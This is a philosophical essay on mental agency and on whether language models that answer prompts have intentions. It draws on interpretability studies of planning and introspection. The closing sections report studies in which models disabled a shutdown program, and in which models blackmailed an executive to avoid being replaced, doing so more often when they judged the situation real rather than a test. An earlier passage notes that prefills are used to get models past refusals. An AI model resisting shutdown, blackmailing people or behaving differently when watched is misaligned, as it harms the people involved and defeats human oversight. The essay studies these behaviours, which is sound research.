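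Alfred Mele, another defender of mental action, distinguishes trying to do something from trying to bring it about that one does it. Suppose a woman wants to think of seven animals whose names begin with "g". She can't aim at "giraffe" before she has thought of it, but she can try to bring it about that seven such names occur to her. She keeps her attention on the task, counts the names as they come and rejects "jackal". When Mele tries to remember what he had for dinner on a certain day, he asks himself what else he did that day.

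Strawson could reply that all this only sets the scene. The disagreement is then partly about whether the arrival of "giraffe" is itself an action. Frankfurt's driver suggests that it doesn't have to be. The driver does not push the car, and the woman does not push "giraffe" into her mind, but each is ready to intervene. Strawson may therefore be right about how single thoughts arrive but wrong to conclude that people do so little of their thinking.

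### Feeling in control and being in control

Strawson also relied on his own experience of thinking, which feels mostly passive to him. Seli suspects that Strawson's beliefs about the mind may have produced this feeling. Seli cites an experiment by Lynn and colleagues in which people read essays that argued against free will. People tend to perceive the interval between a voluntary act and its effect as shorter than it is, and some researchers take this as a sign of feeling in control. Those who had read the essays shortened the interval less. The experiment tested bodily actions, so it supports Seli's suspicion only indirectly.

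People can also feel in control when they are not. In an experiment by Wegner and Wheatley, two people jointly moved a cursor around a screen showing about 50 items. One worked for the experimenters and forced some of the stops. The other heard the target item's name through headphones 30, 5 or 1 seconds before a forced stop, or 1 second after it. The closer the name came before the stop, the more strongly that person rated the stop as intended.

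A thinker's readiness to correct a thought is better evidence of control than how the thought feels. Philosophy Talk's *Thinking and Mental Action* contrasts solving a crossword clue with mind wandering. A solver who starts thinking about lunch brings her attention back to the clue, whereas someone whose mind is wandering lets it drift. The Brains Blog's *Mental actions* argues that mind wandering is as active as walking aimlessly around an unfamiliar city. But the walker knows that he is walking, so the comparison suits a person who has decided to daydream better than a reader who reaches the bottom of a page and finds that she has been thinking about her holiday.

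Philosophers still disagree about how much of our thinking we control. Peacocke reports Thomas Metzinger's view that two-thirds of conscious mental life is not active. Li (2026) describes a similar dispute about belief in *Belief, Agency, and the Spontaneity of Consciousness*. Some philosophers hold that people exercise agency only in what they do before they come to believe something. On their view, the husband can go back and try the door handle, but what he then believes about the door is not something he does.

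Whether something prompted an act doesn't determine whether the act is fully a person's own. A pupil whose teacher asks her for 17 times 24 did not choose to think about it, but she picks a method, follows the steps and corrects her mistake. A tune may go round in a man's head all afternoon without any cue that anyone could find, and he may be unable to stop it. If he is a composer and begins to write the tune down and change the ending, he is then doing something with it.

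## What a prompt does inside a language model

Anyone who runs a language model can give it the same prompt a thousand times, or change one condition and keep the others fixed, and count how often the reply changes. We can therefore measure what a question contributes to the model's answer. Nobody could settle Hume's dispute with Reid this way, and we could only guess at the question's contribution for the husband in the car, because we can't put a person back in exactly the same state and ask him again.

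### From a question to a word

Suppose someone writing a story types "Did you lock the door?" to a language model that supplies the husband's lines. The program first divides the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The list for "door" starts out the same in every text. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, each of many layers then adds information from earlier tokens to each list, through a process called attention, and refines the result. The list for "door" can then come to reflect that someone is asking about locking it. The model's weights control every step and stay the same from one conversation to the next, while the lists, which researchers call activations, belong to a single computation.

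At the end, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A real vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, but suppose that there are only three, "Yes", "No" and "Maybe", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, and exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. The denominator adds up the numerator's value for every token, so that the probabilities sum to 1. *T* is the temperature, which the user or operator can set.

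At temperature 1, the three quantities are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by this total gives the probabilities. At temperature 0.5, dividing the scores by *T* doubles them to 4, 2 and 0. The quantities are then 54.598, 7.389 and 1, with a total of 62.987.

| Token | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
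| No | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| Maybe | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

A lower temperature therefore raises the probability of the token with the highest score. At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs take the token with the highest score. At a very high temperature, each of the three tokens would have a probability close to one third.

The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. It repeats the computation on the longer text until the reply is complete. After the first token, the model is responding partly to its own output. In this respect it is more like Dewey's child, whose own movements changed what he saw, than like a knee-jerk reflex.

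### Changing one thing at a time

A program can draw a token by picking a random number between 0 and 1. In the example at temperature 1, a number below 0.665 gives "Yes", a number from there up to 0.910 gives "No", and anything higher gives "Maybe". The husband in the story therefore says yes if the number is 0.50 and no if it is 0.70, although the prompt and the weights are the same. The difference then grows because the chosen word becomes part of the input. The story may go on to the traffic after "Yes", or the couple may have to turn round after "No".

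If the weights and the random number (0.50) stay the same and only the prompt changes, to "Did you forget to lock the door?", the model might give "No" a score of 2 and "Yes" a score of 1. It would then answer "Yes" only if the random number were below 0.245, so 0.50 would produce "No".

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave two versions of a language model the same eight prompts, which left the topic open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". One version had only learned to predict text, and the other had further training as an assistant. Each version answered each prompt 50 times. For all eight prompts, the assistant version covered fewer topics and returned to its most common topic more often. Both versions received the same words, so the difference came from their weights.

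Given the same prompt, weights and random numbers, a model produces the same reply, apart from small differences in how computers round numbers. Hume expected the same of the husband. The model could have replied "No" to the original question only in the sense that a different random number would have produced that reply. The model doesn't choose the number, so the draw gives it no more control over its reply than the coin-operated player had over its songs.

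### The prompt as a trigger

In Dretske's terms, the prompt is the triggering cause of the reply. Training is a structuring cause, because it set the weights that make this prompt lead to this reply. The user is like the woman who moves a computer mouse, but the people who trained the model knew less about what they were making than the people who programmed her computer. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights, and nobody can reliably predict everything a model will be able to do before training it.

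The strong claim is false of language models. Changing only the prompt changes the probability of each possible next token, and anyone running the model can repeat this as often as she likes. The prompt also passes Hart and Honoré's test, because at temperature 0 the prompt, the weights and a working computer are together sufficient for the reply, while the weights and computer alone are not. A defender of the strong claim could require a necessary connection between cause and effect, as Malebranche did, but then the weights would not be a cause of the reply either, because the power could fail.

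A prompt is also usually a very specific cause, unlike the coin in the last section. It affects a reply's topic, language, length and tone. If someone asks for the capital of Peru and then the capital of Kenya, the answer changes with the question. If the prompt is "Repeat the line below" followed by a line, it determines nearly every word of the reply.

The weak claim, that the prompt does not fix what follows, is hardly true of "Repeat the line below" and much more true of "Think of a food". Chance and the model's weights can each settle what a prompt leaves open. In the door example, the entropy of the next token is 1.20 bits at temperature 1 and 0.64 bits at temperature 0.5, and all of it comes from chance. At temperature 0 the entropy is zero, so chance plays no part. "Think of a food" still does not name a food, so if the model writes about ramen every time, the weights must account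 for the choice.

At temperature 0, the prompt fixes a given model's reply, but another model may reply differently to the same prompt, as with the ten husbands who heard the same question. This variation between models is closer to the human case than the random draw is, because it comes from what training has left in each model's weights, which is at least something lasting about that model. But a jukebox also has lasting contents, and nobody thinks it contributes to the music as a musician does.

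### What the user did not ask for

A woman asks a travel company's chatbot for a quiet hotel in Lisbon. The chatbot mentions that the city is hilly, advises her to check prices before booking, and recommends a hotel the company owns. She didn't ask for any of these details, and each may have a different source.

The remark about hills probably comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in text that often runs to trillions of words. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model can learn quite specific things this way. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) report in *Transforming Agency* that ChatGPT completed "Elephants don't play" with "chess", though nothing in the prompt concerns board games. It probably did so because "Elephants Don't Play Chess" is the title of an often-cited robotics paper.

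The advice about prices more likely comes from later training. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how developers turn a model that only continues text into one that converses. They train it on examples of prompts with good replies, then adjust it to favour the kinds of reply that people ranked higher, for instance for being more helpful or honest. At this stage a model can acquire habits that no user requests, such as adding a warning.

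The model may recommend the company's own hotel because of hidden instructions. The operator of a chatbot can begin every conversation with text the user does not see, and might use it to tell the model to recommend certain hotels. These instructions are part of the prompt and do not alter the weights, but they change what the woman's question leads the model to say, much as Holland's light changed what a tone led a rat to do. Their effect may look to her like part of the model's character, though the operator can delete the instructions in a moment.

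Experiments can often separate these sources. If the recommendation disappears when the operator deletes the instructions, the instructions were one of its causes. To separate the two stages of training, researchers can compare copies of a model saved during training. G. and Lindsey did this with OLMo-3, a model with 32 billion weights, and measured how uncertain each copy was about the next token in different texts. The pretrained copy was about as uncertain with its own text as with text from other models. After training on example conversations, the model was less uncertain with its own text, but only when that text was in the assistant's part of the conversation. After a further stage, in which the model learned from people's preferences between replies, the difference also appeared elsewhere. So the model came to process its own text differently because of later training, not pretraining.

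Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding, from the way models work, that they do nothing except predict the next token. This conclusion ignores later training and confuses what the training rewarded with everything the trained model does. A student who learns French only to pass an examination may still be able to use it for other things. But because a model produces one token at a time, there is a question of whether its next word depends only on the words so far, or whether something inside it already concerns a word it will produce much later.

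### A rhyme that arrives before its line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, examined this question in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model might have chosen the rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line, or "rabbit" might have influenced the line from the start.

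It is hard to tell from the model's activations how it arrived at "rabbit", because each of its units takes part in many unrelated computations. The researchers therefore trained a second model to imitate part of the first. Its 30 million units, called features, are easier to interpret because many are active only for one recognisable thing, such as a particular word. The researchers followed the connections between features to work out how the original model, Claude, might have produced "rabbit", then tested each explanation by changing the corresponding activity in Claude.

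They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had helped activate them. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like" in the middle of the line, setting up a comparison with an animal. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". This kind of change had an effect at the line break but not at the other tokens they tried.

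The researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" at this point in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the matching word in 70 per cent of cases. One poem began with the silver moon and its gentle light, and its second line originally ended in "the peaceful night". When they added the "green" feature, the line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

This is good evidence that an inner state can steer what Claude writes several words later. The poem's first line and the weights were the same in both versions, and changing the inner state was enough to change the whole second line. But in the ordinary case, the prompt and the weights produced that state. The second line had to rhyme with "grab it", and the carrot in the first line probably made "rabbit" more likely than "habit". The prompt can therefore still be a cause of the reply, by producing the state that steers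 it.

Lindsey and his colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their method missed some of the words. They estimated that the method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to write about the successes. The second model imitates Claude imperfectly and does not explain how attention moves information between tokens. The tests on Claude itself are more reliable than the maps of features, but they succeeded in only 70 per cent of poems.

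### Looking for plans in other models

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for the same thing in Qwen-3, a family of smaller, downloadable models. Ameisen had also worked on the study of Claude. They argued that an inner state counts as planning only if it causes both the later word and the model's preparation for it. Finding a future word in the model's activations is not enough. A program that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on does no planning, yet one can predict its later outputs from its present state.

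The difference matters in a sentence such as "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may have an inner state for "Austin" as soon as it processes "Texas", and this state may later cause it to write "Austin". But it does not need that state to write "is", since "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

The models did better with short-range planning. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" rather than "a" if the next word will be "accountant". The largest model tested this way, with 14 billion weights, wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the planned noun made the models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them to five times their usual activity made mid-sized models much better at it.

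The results for poetry were weaker. Hanna and Ameisen used 985 opening lines and tried to switch the model from one rhyme to another by changing its activations at the end of the first line. In the larger models, this produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is fairly good given that the best of them produced an ordinary rhyme only about 60 per cent of the time. Some of the words before the rhyme also changed, but these changes did not make the new rhyme more likely. When they removed the last word and pushed the model towards the new rhyme, the model was as likely to produce that rhyme from the original line as from the changed one.

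So these models often chose a rhyme in advance but didn't write a line that led up to it. This counts against assuming that every model that rhymes plans whole lines, though it doesn't refute the study of Claude, a different model. Hanna and Ameisen found that larger models planned better, and suggested that a model learns to plan only after exhausting simpler ways of predicting text.

Models also differ in where the rhyme can be changed. According to *What's the plan?* (2026), changing activations at the last word of the first line influenced the rhyme in every model tested, but doing so at the line break had a pronounced effect only in two models from Google, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places where a researcher can read off the coming rhyme from places where replacing the activations changes it. This is a sensible precaution, because activations can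 indicate the coming rhyme without influencing it.

### Words put in a model's mouth

Asking a model whether it meant to write something is an unreliable way to find out, because models often describe their own workings inaccurately. Lindsey and his colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and then to explain how it had got 95. It described adding the last digits and carrying the 1, as taught in school. Inside the model, one group of features had estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. The model had apparently learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it.

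In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed a model's inner states and checked whether its answers about itself changed too. One test used a prefill, which is text that someone inserts as if the model had written it. People sometimes use prefills to get a model to do what it would otherwise refuse, for example by starting its reply with an agreement.

Lindsey gave the model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say this or had said it by accident, the model usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

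He then repeated the test with a state corresponding to "bread" planted in the model. To find this state, he recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for many other words. He added the result to the activations at the sentence about the clock, before the inserted answer. The written conversation was the same as before, but the model now often accepted "bread" as its own answer and sometimes invented a reason why the sentence had made it think of bread.

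Lindsey ran the test on 50 random pairs of sentences and words. Planting a state for a different word did not have the same effect, so the model was not just responding to being disturbed. Planting "bread" after the inserted answer, during the question about whether the model had meant it, did not have that effect either. The effect was strongest when the state was planted slightly past the middle of the model's layers, and in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested.

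The model's answer about what it meant therefore depends partly on an earlier inner state, not only on the words in the conversation. But the answer can be wrong. Lindsey had chosen the word "bread", and the model accepted it as intended because he had also planted a matching state. The people in Wegner and Wheatley's cursor experiment made a similar mistake. Both they and the model claimed to have intended an event because it matched an earlier idea, though the idea had not caused it.

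The planted state may only have changed how the model interpreted the sentence. If the sentence about the clock seemed to be about bread, "bread" would be a sensible answer, and the model could have accepted it without consulting any earlier intention. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, which shows that it hadn't lost the words, but a person can copy a sentence correctly while misunderstanding it. Lindsey proposed a fairly simple mechanism, in which the model compares the word in its reply with the word its earlier activations had predicted.

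The models were also unreliable in his other tests. When he planted a state in Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether it noticed an injected thought, the model detected and correctly named it only about 20 per cent of the time, even under the best conditions. It reported no injected thought in the 100 trials where he planted nothing. This test worked best at a later layer than the test with the inserted words did, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

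### Swapping the record of a question

G. and Lindsey found a similar effect in Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. They asked the model to think of a food and describe it, then to report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. They could replace the activations the model had stored for the user's question with those from a different question, such as a request to describe haggis.

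When the model had freely chosen another food, this replacement could lead it to report, wrongly, that someone else had started its answer. The researchers produced such false reports for all eight topics they tried, though for some topics this depended on when they made the replacement. The replacement could also cause the opposite mistake. When the researchers inserted "Haggis is" at the start of an answer, the model correctly reported a prefill, but it stopped doing so after they replaced the stored question with the one about haggis. Across five topics, the probability of a correct report fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth.

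G. and Lindsey interpret these results as evidence that the model compares its answer with a stored intention. However, the replacement also changed the model's record of what the user had asked. If the record shows a question about haggis and the answer is about pizza, the model could detect the mismatch without having had any intention. The result therefore shows that the report depends on stored inner states, but it is weaker evidence that those states represent what the model was going to say.

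The replacement worked even after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its report. So the model makes the comparison behind its report when someone asks for the report, and it need not have monitored its words as it produced them. Frankfurt's driver, by contrast, is ready to steer throughout the journey. But the same model also shows signs of a more continuous process. When someone inserted an opening about a topic the model would not have chosen, its uncertainty about later words increased, whether or not anyone asked it for a report.

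Other researchers have repeated the test with injected thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, confirmed that large open models can notice that something unusual has happened, but the models often could not identify the injected thought and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". This suggests that a model may detect a disturbance without knowing its content. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, attribute the ability largely to training after pretraining.

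People don't normally plant activations in a model during a conversation, so tests that insert only words are also useful. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which Claude Opus 4.5 had consistently preferred one of two answers and researchers inserted the other. When asked, the model identified between 9 and 35 per cent of these insertions, depending on the test, and never disowned its own answer.

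The model also often went back to its usual answer without reporting that anyone had interfered. An unfamiliar style mainly made it more likely to report an insertion, whereas a conflict with its preferences mainly made it more likely to change the answer back. A researcher who only asked the model about the inserted words would therefore miss many cases where it corrected them.

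## Whether systems that answer prompts have intentions

When a model changes inserted words back to its usual answer, as Claude Opus 4.5 often did, it looks as if it had meant to give that answer all along. A common objection is that a language model can't mean to do anything, because all it does is answer prompts. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. A language model produces nothing until it receives an input.
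2. What it then produces is a function of that input.
3. Anything related to its surroundings in this way is compelled to act, and never merely inclined.
4. Something that is only ever compelled has no intentions of its own.
5. So a language model has no intentions of its own.

Carchidi has defended the first three steps at length. He concludes that models lack the freedom people show when they speak, which is not quite the same as lacking intentions. But in *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* he objects to researchers describing models as scheming, because the word suggests intentions. He therefore seems to accept something close to the whole argument.

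### Working well and speaking aptly

In 2024 Carchidi compared language models with Chomsky's description of ordinary speech. He found that stimuli control what the models say. He called their ability to combine words in endless new ways a weak kind of unboundedness, because he doubted that they use the words to express thoughts. Their replies often suit the person who asked, but only because developers have trained them on people's judgements until they do. He called this functional appropriateness, since the replies serve a goal someone else set. He also thought that because a model needs this training, it can't use language appropriately by itself. That conclusion seems hasty, because children say many unsuitable things until adults correct them.

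Carchidi did not think a machine would prove it had intentions by passing Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to both. He pointed out that the machine has no choice about taking part. But he allowed that someone might one day build a machine that acts without prompting.

The 2026 preprint *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* adds a comparison with Skinner, who, Chomsky complained, could name the stimulus for a remark only after hearing it. With a language model, anyone can point to the prompt before the reply appears, so the prompt does explain why the model produced something. On this view, a model either functions or malfunctions, and people decide which by their own standards. GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth on a simulated bar examination and GPT-4 in the top tenth, which the preprint treats as one machine working better than another.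 It makes the same point about an OpenAI model that disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each run depended on its input in the usual way, and would have done so even if the model in some sense knew that the disproof was correct.

Carchidi holds that a person's remark is appropriate in a different way from a model's output. It serves no fixed goal in the surroundings, and listeners recognise it as fitting without treating the speaker as an extension of themselves. But he also says that because speech is free of stimuli, it can't be appropriate by virtue of being caused by them. If human appropriateness means fitting a situation without being caused by it, models lack it by definition, and people may lack it too. To show that people have it, he would need independent evidence that their surroundings don't cause what they say. The evidence from Chomsky supports only the weaker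 conclusion that their surroundings don't determine it.

### An interpreter in court

A system that needs an input may still have control over its output. A court interpreter says nothing until the witness speaks, and what she says then depends almost entirely on him. Yet she means to translate him accurately, and if he says the car was blue and she hears herself say "green", she corrects it. Her work fits the first two steps of the argument about as well as a model's does, and she has intentions throughout.

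Carchidi could answer that the interpreter took the job and can walk out of the courtroom, whereas a model always responds. Models do refuse some requests, but a refusal is still an output. He also says that a model responds unless someone has programmed it otherwise, and the preprint adds that such programming only reinforces the point. This makes the claim very hard to test, because if a model stays silent, ends a conversation or does something unexpected, he can always attribute it to programming or training. Chomsky found much the same fault in Skinner's account of speech.

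The output of a system that answers prompts is a function of its prompt, but we can infer little from this about whether the system has intentions. A function only has to give the same output whenever it gets the same input. A good pupil's answer to a multiplication problem and a calculator's answer are both functions of the question, but only the pupil checks her work. When Claude wrote its rhyming couplet, the second line depended on the prompt, and the word Claude had planned still influenced the line.

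The random draw of each token doesn't make a model free. As Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, chance makes the output less certain without making the model its author. A man who tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants has decided to let the coin settle it and can still ignore the result, whereas a model doesn't decide to draw at random. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* likewise argues that giving a system a random starting point would not show that it could use language aptly for purposes of its own.

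The step from "function" to "compelled" is the weakest. In a minimal sense, the question about the door did incline the model in the last section to say yes, since it made that answer the most likely but not certain. It matters more whether the meaning of the question can serve as a reason for the answer, and we can't tell this from the fact that the model needed a prompt.

Being compelled to do something also does not rule out intending to do it. A cashier who hands over money because a robber has a gun is compelled in the ordinary sense, but she hands it over intentionally. If "compelled" instead means that causes determine what she does, many philosophers would say that this is true of everyone, and they still distinguish deliberately handing over money from accidentally dropping it.

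The argument from prompt-dependence therefore does not prove that a model lacks intentions. It does draw attention to the words "of its own", because the interpreter cares about something besides the witness's last sentence, and it is fair to ask whether a model does.

### Chomsky's mystery as an engineering problem

Some linguists and psychologists think language models count against the idea that creative speech is beyond explanation. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that linguists can learn a great deal from these systems. In a commentary published with that article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, *Large language models illuminate the mechanistic underpinnings of the creative aspect*, Sripada, McInnerney and Lewis (2026) call language models the first workable scientific models of creative language use, which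 Chomsky thought would stay a mystery.

Sripada and colleagues list four mechanisms that could explain it. A model has millions of features, which let it register fine differences between situations. Attention picks out the parts of a conversation that matter for the next word. Because the model writes one token at a time, it can build sentences that nobody has written before. Reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever earns a reward, then adjusts the replies to suit people's aims. They think earlier programs failed because their designers built them for narrow tasks, with too few of these resources. They admit that models still have trouble with irony and indirect requests.

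The argument from language models is strongest on appropriateness. A language model, unlike a calculator, gives fitting replies on almost any subject, and nobody doubts that its replies are caused. So people's ability to find apt remarks among endless possible ones is no longer much reason to think that their remarks are uncaused.

The commentary is less convincing about freedom from stimuli. Sripada and colleagues take this freedom to mean going beyond simple links between stimulus and response, which models do. Carchidi takes it to mean that nothing in the surroundings controls a remark. He would say that Sripada and colleagues have explained how a model produces sentences, but not how anyone comes to use them freely. They have explained more than he would allow, because choosing which sentence suits a conversation is part of using language, but they haven't explained why someone starts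 a conversation about her holiday when nobody has asked.

Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, rejects Carchidi's conclusion more bluntly. He asks whether ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users can all be unable to tell competent language from parroting. Large numbers of people can be wrong, but many of these users hold long conversations, and Cordemoy's parrot gives itself away at the second remark. Using language competently is still different from having aims in using it. Futrell and Mahowald, in their reply to the commentaries, grant that a simple next-word predictor might have no goals, but they think an agent that has to help someone finish code may well need them.

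### Where a goal comes from

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents, mostly for reasons unrelated to prompts. A living thing keeps itself alive by what it does. A cat that catches nothing grows weak, so catching the mouse matters to it. A language model isn't produced by its own activity, or even directly affected by it, since its weights are the same after a conversation as before. It also doesn't generate its own norms or goals. Barandiaran and Almendros add, with less confidence, that it isn't the origin and lasting source of its interactions with its surroundings. They call it a "library-that-talks", which can carry out tasks that have the structure of a purpose without having that purpose itself.

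This explains well why nothing seems to be at stake for a model when it gets a train time wrong. But an intention may not need so much. A nurse working through a list someone else wrote didn't set those goals, but she intends to achieve them. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that she took them on because of things she already cared about, such as her patients or her wages, whereas the explanation of a model's goals ends with what its developers rewarded. That difference is real, but it concerns how the goal arose and why it matters. A state can commit a system to a course of action whatever the state's history.

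Keshet argues that only an agent that can commit itself is morally responsible, and that this requires two things. The first is intrinsic intentionality, meaning its states are about something for the agent itself and not only for people who interpret them. A thermometer that reads 22°C is about the temperature only for whoever looks at it, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. The second is the ability to regard an act as one's own. Someone who promises to ring her brother can later recognise that she has kept or broken the promise. Keshet thinks language models have neither, even when they write out several lines of reasoning and pick one, because they pick by likelihood or score rather than by recognising a reason as a reason.

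Part of Keshet's case is that during training a model sees only the correct earlier words and never samples its own. That describes pretraining, but in reinforcement learning a model produces its own replies and the training adjusts it according to how well they score. His claim that a model's computation involves no ownership of its output also needs qualifying, since models sometimes disown words that a researcher has inserted. Keshet can answer that checking a word against an earlier state is much less than standing by it, just as a bank's computer can detect a forged signature without having promised anything.

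The philosopher Reto Gubelmann reaches a similar conclusion from Kant. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* reports his view that a system merely functions, rather than acting on its own intentions, if its outputs trace back to conditions its creator specified. This test works for a thermostat. It is harder to apply to a language model, because its developers specified a training procedure and some examples but didn't specify that it should plan a rhyme. If specifying the training is enough to rule out intentions, the test might also rule them out in children with strict parents.

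### Predicting a system by what it wants

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does by assuming that it has them and acts sensibly on them. A person playing against a chess program does best to assume that it wants to protect its queen, even if that goal isn't written anywhere in the program. Futrell and Mahowald repeat Dennett's example of the belief that the moon isn't made of cheese. Most people believe this without ever having thought it, so there may be no particular state in their heads that corresponds to the belief.

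Interpretationism is the view that a system has a desire if attributing that desire to it reliably predicts its behavior. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this view to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). Suppose someone asks a chatbot about trains. Assuming that it wants to predict the next token barely helps predict its answer, but assuming that it wants to help the person asking leads us to expect that it will give times and mention a strike. If the second assumption keeps working in new cases, an interpretationist will say that the chatbot wants to help. Critics object that this test attributes desires too readily, since one can also predict a thermostat by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees. Dennett accepted that consequence and held that a thermostat differs from a person in degree.

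Many language-model agents store their plans as text, which gives researchers something more definite to examine. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 characters, all run by a language model, in a simulated town. The program recorded what each character observed and planned, and fed the relevant notes back to the model. The researchers gave one character, Isabella, the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Twelve others received invitations, and five came. When asked why they had stayed away, three of the other seven mentioned something else they had to do. The remaining four said they were interested in the party, but they had never made a plan to go.

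Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that agents built like this have beliefs and desires, because their stored notes play the same role that beliefs and desires play in us. The party partly supports their argument. A guest whose plan says "5 p.m., party" goes because of that note, and deleting it would probably keep him at home. But the four absent guests produced the right words about the party even though nothing in the program committed them to going, so what a character says about its wishes isn't enough to show that it has them.

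In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argue that a chatbot's model plays a character, and that the wishes in the conversation belong to the character, as Hamlet's belong to Hamlet. They discuss the game of twenty questions, in which a person picks an object at the start and another player tries to guess it. If someone asks a chatbot to reveal its object and then has it generate the reply again, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, so it probably had no object in mind.

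That is good evidence about twenty questions, but we can't extend it to everything a model does. Claude had a particular word active before it wrote the second line of the couplet, and a model that first writes "teapot" in notes the other player can't see has an answer to keep to. An actor playing Hamlet can also have intentions that Hamlet lacks, such as getting through the speech without coughing. The idea of role-play shows that "I want" in a reply may describe only the character, but it leaves open whether the system playing the character has any aims.

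### Looking for a goal in what a system does

A system that has a goal should keep pursuing it when someone rewords the request or puts an obstacle in the way. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish tested something close to this in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models a series of simple mathematical problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown program and continued with the problems, in the most extreme case 97 per cent of the time. In an early version of the test, OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when the prompt also told it to allow the shutdown.

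The drop from 79 to 7 doesn't show that o3 had no goal, since a person with a goal may also stop when told to. Another result is harder to explain by a settled aim. Developers usually put their most important instructions in the system prompt, a separate part of the prompt. The models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow the shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. If they had weighed finishing the task against obeying the people in charge, moving the instruction to the system prompt should have made them more obedient.

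Goals can also fade. Rauno Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Every model drifted to some extent, and drift increased as the models became more likely to repeat patterns from earlier in the text.

Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how much of its ability a model uses for the goal it has been given. A model that builds a low tower of blocks may be bad at measuring blocks, or it may be able to measure them and not bother. So the researchers tested the separate skills first and worked out what the model could achieve if it used them fully. One can express the comparison as a fraction:

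goal-directedness = (actual result − result of acting at random) / (result at full ability − result of acting at random)

Suppose random stacking gives a tower of 10 centimetres, the model's skills should allow one of 30, and the model builds one of 25. It has gained 15 of a possible 20 centimetres over random stacking, so its goal-directedness score is 0.75. Everitt and his colleagues found that a model's score was fairly consistent across tasks and that encouragement in the prompt changed it only moderately. Most models were not fully goal-directed.

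Measuring how hard a system works towards an assigned goal separates effort from skill, which success rates alone can't do. But it can miss intentions unrelated to that goal. A bored clerk may firmly intend to leave at five, yet he would get a low score if he did half the work he could.

The best-known results come from scenarios in which a model does something nobody requested. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, put models in charge of a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs. In another version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that the situation was a test.

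*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* replies that the test environment produces such behaviour, so "blackmail" describes what the model wrote and not an aim. The environment certainly contributed, since the researchers supplied both the affair and the threat. But the prompt does not fully explain the behaviour. It contained no instruction to blackmail anyone, and an engineer who wants to predict what the model will do in a different office has to know what in the model led it to use the affair.

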